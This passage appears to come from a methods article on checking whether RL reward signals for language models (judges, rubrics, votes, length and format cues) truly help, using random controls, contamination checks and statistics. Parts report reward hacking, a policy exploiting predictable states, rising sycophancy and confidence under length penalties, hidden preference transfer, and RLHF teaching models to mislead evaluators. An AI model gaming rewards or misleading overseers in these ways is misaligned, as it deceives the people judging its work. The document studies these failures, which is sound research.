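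The second row is less clear. Gwak and Ritter's bonus could change a response's reward by at most 0.05. But if all the responses in a group agree, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO rescales those differences to the usual size, so the bonus produces updates from groups that otherwise would have none. The random control also did this, and finished only 0.5 points above the plain majority vote. The real bonus finished 1.6 points above the random one, but Gwak and Ritter also report a paired estimate of 1.23 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 2.54. This is weak evidence that the content of the bonus mattered.

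A related experiment in the same paper shows how a random control can reverse a conclusion. Gwak and Ritter trained the model on pairs of correct responses to prefer the one it had written with more confidence. Its average score rose by 0.9 points over the untrained model, which would look like a small success without the control. When chance decided the preferred response, the score rose by 1.9 points. Both models had first trained on the same set of correct responses, which probably explains much of the gain.

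Shuffling the outcome labels lowered the score by 1.7 points, and removing them from the weighting lowered it by 2.4. The labels seem to help, but each version was run only once, so chance could account for differences of this size.

### Information of the wrong kind

Wang's prediction reward did much worse than random rewards, even though a rule checked every prediction against what happened. The reward carried information about how predictable the agent's surroundings were. Training led the agent into repetitive situations, where its predictions were almost always right but it completed hardly any tasks. Random rewards with the same variance also did harm, but the agent couldn't learn to exploit them. So a difference between a real reward and a random one, in either direction, shows only that the real reward contains some information that affects the policy.

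That information may be very hard to spot. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a language model that had been instructed or trained to love a particular animal, such as elephants. The reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it. The lists could not include the animals' names, and the small models never had access to the judge's instruction.

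Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the trained model's preferences shifted detectably toward its judge's animal. This happened even with some lists that contained only numbers. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%.

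Shuffling the judge's scores would break this connection, so a comparison with a shuffled run could correctly show that the reward carries information, but not that the information is a preference for elephants. Comparing the paired judges can show this because they differ in only one respect. Both runs in each pair also learned things unrelated to animals, such as the format of the lists, and these shared changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the animal effect. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, the models no longer acquired the preference.

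## How much of a gain can simple cues explain?

A reward that beats random and shuffled scores may still reflect something much simpler than its designers believe, such as a preference for long answers. To test this, a researcher can train the same model on a reward based only on that simple cue and compare the gains.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made an early and influential comparison of this kind, using the reward models of the time. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of prompt: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). In the standard runs, a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse answers gave the scores. In the control runs, the score depended only on length:

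r = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of 78 tokens received a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens received 1, regardless of content.

Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won and, in brackets, the mean length of its answers in tokens.

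| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Trained on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Starting model, longest of 8 answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced almost all of the measured benefit. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that preference can't explain the whole gain. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the model before length training gave longer answers than the length-trained model produced, yet these won only about half the time. Training on length must therefore have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged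 padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. They didn't train a model on random rewards, so an optimiser artefact could also have contributed.

They also sorted answers by length into bins of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after standard training within each bin. Among answers of similar length, the increase in reward was only 2% of the overall increase on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

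Preference data can contain a useful signal besides length even when a policy trained on them only ties with a length control. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model. The resulting policy wrote answers of only 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy, so the data contained a useful signal that the original reward model had partly missed. On WebGPT, the same balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides length.

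### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Developers who find that a reward model gives longer responses higher scores often subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They used four seeds each for λ = 0, 4 and 8.

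As the length penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that training pressure moves from the penalised feature to another that the reward model also favours. Part of the drop in accuracy may instead have come from shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

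A developer who checks the corrected reward only on a fixed set of answers can easily miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy later writes, and the fixed set doesn't contain that information. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had succeeded.

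They also retested a published method that removes the overall correlation between reward and length. Across five reward models, it lowered the average size of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Only this within-prompt correlation affects training with GRPO.

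To detect substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend taking at least two different starting models and either training each one briefly or selecting the highest-scoring of several answers from each. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. The same measurements are useful for a length control, because two models with equally long answers may still differ in how confident they sound.

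### A reward for format

A model may fail a mathematics test because the checker cannot read the format of its answer. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models with GRPO on three rewards: one for correct answers, one for well-formed mathematical answers whether right or wrong, and one that also favoured responses about half as long as the limit. The scores below are average percentages on three mathematics tests, and the last two columns divide each gain by the gain from correct-answer rewards.

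| Model | Untrained | Correct answers | Format | Format and length | Share of gain, format | Share of gain, format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 100% | 105% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 58% | 85% |
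| Mistral-7B, mathematics version | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% | 88% |

Xin and colleagues emphasise that rewards for format and length together reached at least 92% of the score from correct-answer rewards on every model. This comparison overstates the effect of format and length, because the untrained Llama model already had 48% of that score. Format alone explains most of the gain on the Qwen models but less than half of it on Mistral. If training with a judge raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, the model might therefore have learned only to present its answers properly. The same gain on Mistral would be much harder to explain that way.

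There is only weak evidence that rewarding format and length works better than rewarding correct answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. More than half of the 3.8-point lead comes from two extra problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. The evidence for a large gain over the untrained model is stronger. That gain remained with clipping switched off. On three tests chosen to avoid contamination, rewarding format alone also raised the average score from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for rewarding correct answers. Xin and colleagues had no random-reward run either, so part of their format gains may come from the optimiser.

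Their experiments also show that a length control needs a sensible target. A reward that simply grew with length, combined with a correctness reward, soon pushed responses past the length limit. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were cut off, often before the final answer. A model-based reward could beat this control just by avoiding this truncation.

### Majority votes and confidence

A model can also supply its own reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide such rewards into those based on agreement, such as a majority vote, and those based on certainty. A certainty reward depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, for example by favouring responses in which one next token is much more probable than the others. Neither kind uses an answer key or a second model, so a judge that does no better than these rewards adds little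 to what the model could supply itself.

He et al. argue that all of these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps if its most confident answers are usually right. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended mainly on the starting model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the fall to a feedback loop in which wrong majority answers become more common and then earn more reward. Leaving out the wrong labels stabilised training. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on when it is made. A judge that only equals a majority vote at step 100 could beat it at step 500 just because performance under the vote had collapsed.

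Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared rewards without running a full training run for each. They calculated the update that each reward would cause on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then measured how closely it pointed in the direction of the update from correct-answer rewards. Updates from different prompts vary a lot, so they corrected for this noise:

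c = X / √(Y × Z)

They split the prompts into two halves. X is the cosine between the proxy reward's update on one half and the correct-answer update on the other. Y and Z are the cosines between each reward's own updates on the two halves. A value of 1 means the two rewards push the model in the same direction on average, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Reward | Agreement with correct-answer rewards |
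|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 0.982 |
| Confidence, adjusted for length | 0.969 |
| Confidence, unadjusted | 0.902 |
| Length | −0.415 |

The reward model and the majority vote both gave very good directions, but the vote needed no extra model. A gain from this reward model would therefore be weak evidence that it recognised sound reasoning, unless the gain was larger than that from a run with majority votes. How a cue relates to correctness depends on the task. Rewarding long answers would have pushed this model away from correctness, so a sensible length control here would reward short answers, whose agreement would be +0.415. Confidence was also less reliable on two instruction-tuned Llama models, with agreement of 0.76 to 0.79 after adjusting for length.

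Near-perfect agreement at the start doesn't guarantee equal results. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training with majority-vote rewards raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for correct-answer rewards. When they scored the most common of 64 answers instead, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. The vote reproduced 90% of the first gain but only about a quarter of the second. A judge could therefore produce no larger gain than a vote on single answers and still improve the model in ways the vote did not.

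Training on votes also did more than strengthen each problem's most common answer. The untrained model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. Training on votes corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would. None of the 66 was used in training. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in its answers, and the rest comes from rewards on other problems. This qualifies He and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, because 20 steps may be too few for the later decline to appear.

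A majority vote needs a final answer that a program can extract, so it doesn't work directly for essays or medical advice. One substitute, described by He and colleagues, groups responses by meaning and rewards each according to the size of its group. This could serve as a control for a judge of open-ended answers.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, combines several of these controls. Researchers often subtract the accuracy of a random-reward run from that of a correct-reward run and treat the difference as the value of the reward. Gao points out that a majority vote might have achieved much of that difference, and splits the total gain accordingly:

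correct − untrained = (random − untrained) + (vote − random) + (correct − vote)

Gao attributes the first part to noise, the second to elicitation and the third to the design of the reward. The equation is always true because the intermediate terms cancel, so it doesn't show whether these attributions are correct.

Most of Gao's results come from a simulator that represents each problem by one number, its prior strength. This is the probability that the untrained model's most common answer is correct. The table gives two of these results as changes in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the last row applies the same subtraction to the MATH-500 results that Shao and colleagues reported in June 2025.

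| | Noise | Elicitation | Reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, prior strength 0.80 | −0.002 | +0.116 | +0.007 |
| Simulator, prior strength 0.35 | −0.002 | −0.053 | +0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, real training | +0.214 | +0.057 | +0.020 |

In the simulator, a model with a strong prior gains almost as much from votes as from correct answers. With a weak prior, votes reinforce wrong answers, and only an informative reward helps. This may explain why the same reward can seem worthless on one model and essential on another.

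But the simulator assumes there is no optimiser effect. Random rewards changed its accuracy by at most 0.003 at any prior strength, which Gao treats as a successful check. Real training can give a different result, as the last row shows. The simulator uses a single number for each problem, which leaves out habits, such as writing code, that noise can change in a real model. It also has no obvious way to represent how rewards on one problem affect answers to another, which Wilson and colleagues found to be the dominant influence. Gao's audits of "published results" for Qwen-like and Llama-like models are also simulations, so the finding that elicitation made up 98% of the Qwen-like gain over random rewards is weak evidence about the real model. The corresponding share in the last row, which comes from real training, is 74%.

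Gao also ran a small test on Llama-3.2-1B without training it. The model answered each of 24 school-level mathematics problems six times. Its average accuracy was 35%, its most common answer was right on 11 problems (46%), and at least one answer was right on 17 (71%). Gao attributes the increase from 46% to 71% to reward design, but it measures how much someone with the answer key could gain by picking the best of the six answers. A model trained on correct-answer rewards might gain more or less.

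Real GRPO runs on two small models went in the predicted directions, but the test had only 50 problems. Compared with random rewards, vote rewards led to two more correct answers on Qwen2.5-1.5B and one fewer on Llama-3.2-1B. Llama was supposed to have the weaker prior, yet it started with the higher score, 50% against 44%. These runs can't establish that elicitation changes sign with the strength of the prior. Gao's subtraction is still useful when all four accuracies come from real training with enough seeds and test problems.

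### What does a detailed rubric add?

A developer who writes a rubric for every prompt can check whether the work was worthwhile by comparing the results with those from the same judge model given a short, general instruction. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ActReview*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to review scientific papers. The model's two tasks were to identify a weakness in a paper and to suggest how to fix it.

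The model first learned from examples, then trained with GRPO on one of three rewards. The first reward used one fixed rubric for each task, the second used the judge's score without a rubric, and the third used a separate rubric for each weakness in each paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics for the third reward from two reference answers and a sample of attempts by the model being trained.

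| Training | Identifying weaknesses, overall | Suggesting fixes, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Plus fixed rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Plus judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Plus specific rubrics | 69.3 | 73.4 |

For suggested fixes, the specific rubrics improved results by 10.6 points over training on examples alone. The judge without a rubric improved them by 5.9, so a little over half of the gain didn't require rubrics. The remaining 4.7 points are the best estimate of what the specific rubrics contributed. The fixed rubric produced no gain on this task, which makes it less likely that GRPO alone caused the other gains, though a random-reward run would have tested this properly.

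The design is good, but the measurement is weak because GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, scored responses in training and graded the final test. The trained model may therefore have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly. Ma and colleagues also had people evaluate the final model, and their judgments generally agreed with GPT-5.4's, but this evaluation compared the model with other systems, not with the versions trained on simpler rewards. The specific rubrics may also have helped because they contained information from the reference answers. Giving the plain judge the same references would show whether dividing that information into criteria adds anything.

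The fixed rubric would have been a misleading control by itself, because the gain over it was 12.4 points, while the gain over the plain judge was only 4.7. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found a fixed rubric weaker than a simple question. They gave judges pairs of right and wrong solutions and counted how often the right one scored higher. With Qwen3-8B judging school-level problems, this happened 88.0% of the time with a yes-or-no question and 74.5% with a fixed rubric. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B judging AIME problems, the figures were 94.9% and 71.8%.

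The two methods also use different scoring scales. The question used the judge's probability of answering "yes", while the rubric produced a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings are more likely to tie, and Shen and colleagues counted a judgement as correct only if the right solution scored strictly higher. With Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, the two methods were almost equal, at 91.0% and 89.7%. A fair control should keep the scoring scale the same and change only the instruction.

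### The control to beat

The real reward should outperform the simplest control reward that shares its obvious correlates. If a judge's scores rise with length among answers to the same prompt, the control should reward length. If they also rise with clear formatting and agreement with the majority, it should reward those too. If the real reward uses a detailed rubric, the control should include a plain judge, which already responds to many such cues.

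The control should also push on each cue about as hard as the real reward does, but GRPO can make it push harder. In the earlier example, a judge gave four answers the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first and third were long, so long answers averaged 0.65 and short ones 0.45. A control that gave every answer the average for its length would keep only the judge's preference for long answers. But GRPO would divide each control score's difference from the mean by the control's own small standard deviation, giving long answers an advantage of +1.00 and short ones −1.00. Under the judge's real scores, the average advantages were +0.37 and −0.37, so the control would push toward length almost three times as hard. Dividing by the standard deviation of the judge's scores instead restores the advantages to ±0.37.

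## Could the gain be a measurement error?

A comparison between a real reward and a control is only as reliable as the scores it uses. The choice of test problems or one lucky training run can create a difference of several points. A badly measured starting score, or a test that was in the model's training data, can create a much larger one.

### Chance in the test

A test score estimates how well a model would do on all problems of the same kind. If a model answers a share p of n independent problems correctly, the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

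SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 70% on 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If it scores 50% on the 30 problems from one year of AIME, the standard error is about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, or about ±4 points for the larger test and ±18 for the smaller one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models problem by problem. Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 problems before training and 74% after. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from −1.6 to +9.6. But both scores come from the same problems, so we can count the problems on which the result changed. If the trained model solves 40 problems that it used to miss and misses 20 that it used to solve, the standard error is √(60 −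 20²/500) / 500, or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from +1.0 to +7.0. This interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the two models differ.

Sampling several answers to each problem also reduces the error. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Sampling four answers per problem then halves the variance, but no number of answers removes more than two thirds of it. On 30 problems, the standard error would fall from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best, because 30 problems are still a small sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 1 to 2 points when several answers to each problem are averaged.

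The simple formula can understate the error when answers are not independent, such as when a test asks several questions about the same passage. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test of this kind. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Running the same evaluation on different computer clusters moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluations on tests as small as AIME 2024.

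### Chance in the training run

These error bars apply to one trained model, but a claim about a reward covers all the models that training on it might produce. Each training run therefore counts as one observation, however many problems the test contains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Comparing the worst run with either of the others would show a gain of more than 7 points from the seed alone.

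In some set-ups, results vary much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning on programming problems and reports a standard deviation over three seeds of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. But three runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, reports two tasks on which 20 runs gave a wider confidence interval than three runs did.

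An exact permutation test requires no assumption about how the scores vary. Suppose that three runs with the real reward all score higher than three runs with a shuffled one. If the reward made no difference, the labels "real" and "shuffled" would be interchangeable, so all 20 ways to label three of the six scores "real" would be equally likely. Two of them separate the scores completely, one with the three highest under "real" and the other with them under "shuffled". The probability of complete separation by chance is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest two-sided p-value possible with three runs per reward, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

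Researchers can also pair the runs, for example by giving both runs in a pair the same seed and prompt order. Without a real effect, each pair is equally likely to favour either reward.

| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs per reward | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 runs per reward | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 runs per reward | 252 | 0.008 |
| 3 pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
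| 8 pairs | 256 | 0.008 |

In each of Schulz's eight pairs of models, one model had control over its rewards and the other did not. All eight pairs differed in the same direction, which gives the 0.008 in the last row.

An exact test on three paired runs can't give a p-value below 0.25, but a t-test can, because it assumes the gains follow a normal distribution. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points in three paired runs, with a p-value of 0.012 from a t-test. The gain is large compared with its spread and is probably real, but the p-value depends heavily on the assumption of normality, which can't be checked with only three values.

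Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs that each reward needs:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 0.05 threshold. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per reward, a 3-point difference about 44, and a 2-point difference about 99. If σ is only 1 point, a 2-point difference takes about four runs per reward, although the formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. It therefore makes sense to measure σ before deciding which gains to look for.

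Testing each model more times helps less than adding training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a simple grid world, detecting a 5-point difference took 43 training seeds. Evaluating each trained agent three times reduced that number only to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

### Picking the best result

If a researcher trains several models and reports only the best, the reported gain will be larger than the reward usually produces. With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that adds about 4 points for three runs and 8 for ten. The distortion can be far larger with random rewards. Mao and colleagues saw a gain of 66.5 points in one run from a set of 16 whose average gain was 4.5.

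Choosing the best checkpoint, or saved version, from a single run has the same effect. Verma picked a search agent checkpoint that had scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. On 500 questions from each source, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. A small test makes this worse because the winning checkpoint probably happened to suit the questions.

Across 24 sets of results in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of stopping every run at the same point raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. The main findings held because both groups benefited, but the ranking reversed in several comparisons where the difference was less than a point. Comparing a real reward's best checkpoint with a control's last one would overstate the real reward's advantage by nearly 2 points. *AIPO*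 (2026) describes a fair procedure, which scores every method on the same held-out part of the training data every ten steps and runs the final tests on each method's highest-scoring checkpoint.

Making many comparisons is another way of selecting a lucky result. Suppose a paper tries five rewards on four tests and none of the rewards works. If the 20 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Results from the same runs are correlated, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here. An exact test needs at least six runs per reward to reach a p-value that low. Researchers can mostly avoid this stricter threshold by naming one main comparison before training starts.

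### Starting scores that are too low

A gain also looks larger if the test underestimates the model before training. This happens when the prompt format is unsuitable, the length limit cuts answers off, or the scoring program misses correct answers. In their 2025 review of seven popular papers, Chandak and colleagues found that some trained models scored lower than their starting models did in a standard evaluation.

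Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. If the model started at 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained on format rewards finished at 63.2%, which would be a loss of 1.1 points.

This subtraction mixes scores from two evaluations. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under a better evaluation. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. They accept that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Their review therefore can't show how much the training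 achieved.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested both sides of the comparison under the same conditions. The table gives some of their results as percent accuracy, averaged over three evaluations on MATH-500 and ten on AIME.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Trained as SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| Trained as LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
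| Trained as Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before further training | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Trained as Open-RS1 | 85.1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained as DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

All three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points, so a better baseline reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Open-RS1 did no better than its starting model, although its developers had reported large gains. DeepScaleR improved on all three tests.

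Even with a shared test script, the choice of settings can determine which model scores higher. One of Verma's trained models, with 14 billion parameters, led its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token, but trailed it by 23.6 points when both could write out a long chain of reasoning first. A single shared setting may therefore suit one model much better than the other.

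Comparing a model trained on the real reward with one trained on a control reward avoids part of the problem, because the comparison doesn't use the untrained model's score. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, and an error in the starting score wouldn't change that gap. The evaluation can still favour one of the trained models, for example if only that model has learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it.

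### Problems the model has seen before

A sound evaluation can still mislead if the test problems were in the model's earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in July 2025, describes a simple check for this. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
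| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On incomplete problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figure was only 2.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on much of MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports the same pattern of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

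To test whether contamination explained the gains from spurious rewards, the researchers behind *Reasoning or Memorization?* wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems at a time and kept 300 for validation. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never earn a reward. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, they used

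r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward made performance collapse.

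They conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports the claim about contamination better than the claim about ability. The long decimal arithmetic problems were new to the model, but they also required different skills from competition mathematics. Writing code that never runs, for example, may help a model set up a competition problem, but it can't produce eight correct decimal places. The two runs also differed in more than the correctness of the reward, because the correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing.

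Memorisation does not easily explain the Minerva Math results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete hardly any of the Minerva Math problems, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* names Minerva Math and MATH-500 as the two tests on which spurious rewards changed its performance most. Either the model had seen the problems in a form that the completion check misses, or something besides memorised problems affected its performance.

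Contamination probably explains part of the gain for Qwen models on older tests, but later results are further evidence that it doesn't explain the whole gain. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which contamination can't explain because the problems did not exist when the model was trained. Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama and QwQ models, though mainly on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi, writing in October 2026, still regard the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

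A contaminated test can also make a good reward look worse than it is. If training on random rewards helps a model retrieve memorised answers, the score of the random-reward control run rises too, and the real reward's lead over it shrinks. Testing on new problems therefore makes both the scores and the comparison between runs fairer.

### When the training set-up is at fault

More seeds and larger tests can't reveal a flaw that affects every run. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the task. It describes this as an unintended result of standard practice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice.

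Researchers who had planned to build on the paper reran part of this experiment and at first got a similar result. Then they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096. In most cases the missing text contained the answer, so the policy could only guess. The reward model scored the arguments without seeing the story, so it could only judge whether they sounded persuasive.

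The researchers then switched to a model that could read more text, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% (chance) in the original experiment. Reward and accuracy now increased together.

But missing text is only part of the explanation. When the researchers put the cuts back but kept their other changes, accuracy was considerably lower, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The different model or the new order of argument and answer must therefore have mattered too. The researchers also repeated only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human evaluators. They found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they did not retrain the model for that task.

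Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because human evaluators often have no time to read long documents. They still maintain that the experiment illustrates unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

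Their defence is reasonable for a study of what happens when evaluators know too little, but it gives weaker support to a claim about standard practice. The paper mentioned neither the cuts nor the missing story, and a developer who noticed them would normally fix them. Much of the reported effect may therefore have come from what the models could read, and the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead.

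## How much error can a reward contain and still teach?

A verifier can make many mistakes and still improve a policy, because right answers only need to receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. The acceptable number of mistakes depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### The index J

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is the index J used earlier to describe coin-flip rewards:

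J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a fair coin, with a and b both at 0.5, has a J of 0. A judge that makes each kind of error 20% of the time has a J of 0.6. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

In GRPO, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table compares a perfect verifier with the judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones.

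| Share of answers that are right | Gap in advantage, perfect verifier | Gap in advantage, judge | Share of accepted answers that are right, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.37 | 31% |

On the harder problem, more than two thirds of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, but right answers still have a clear advantage.

*Rate or Fate?* derives from this how w, the share of wrong answers, changes during training:

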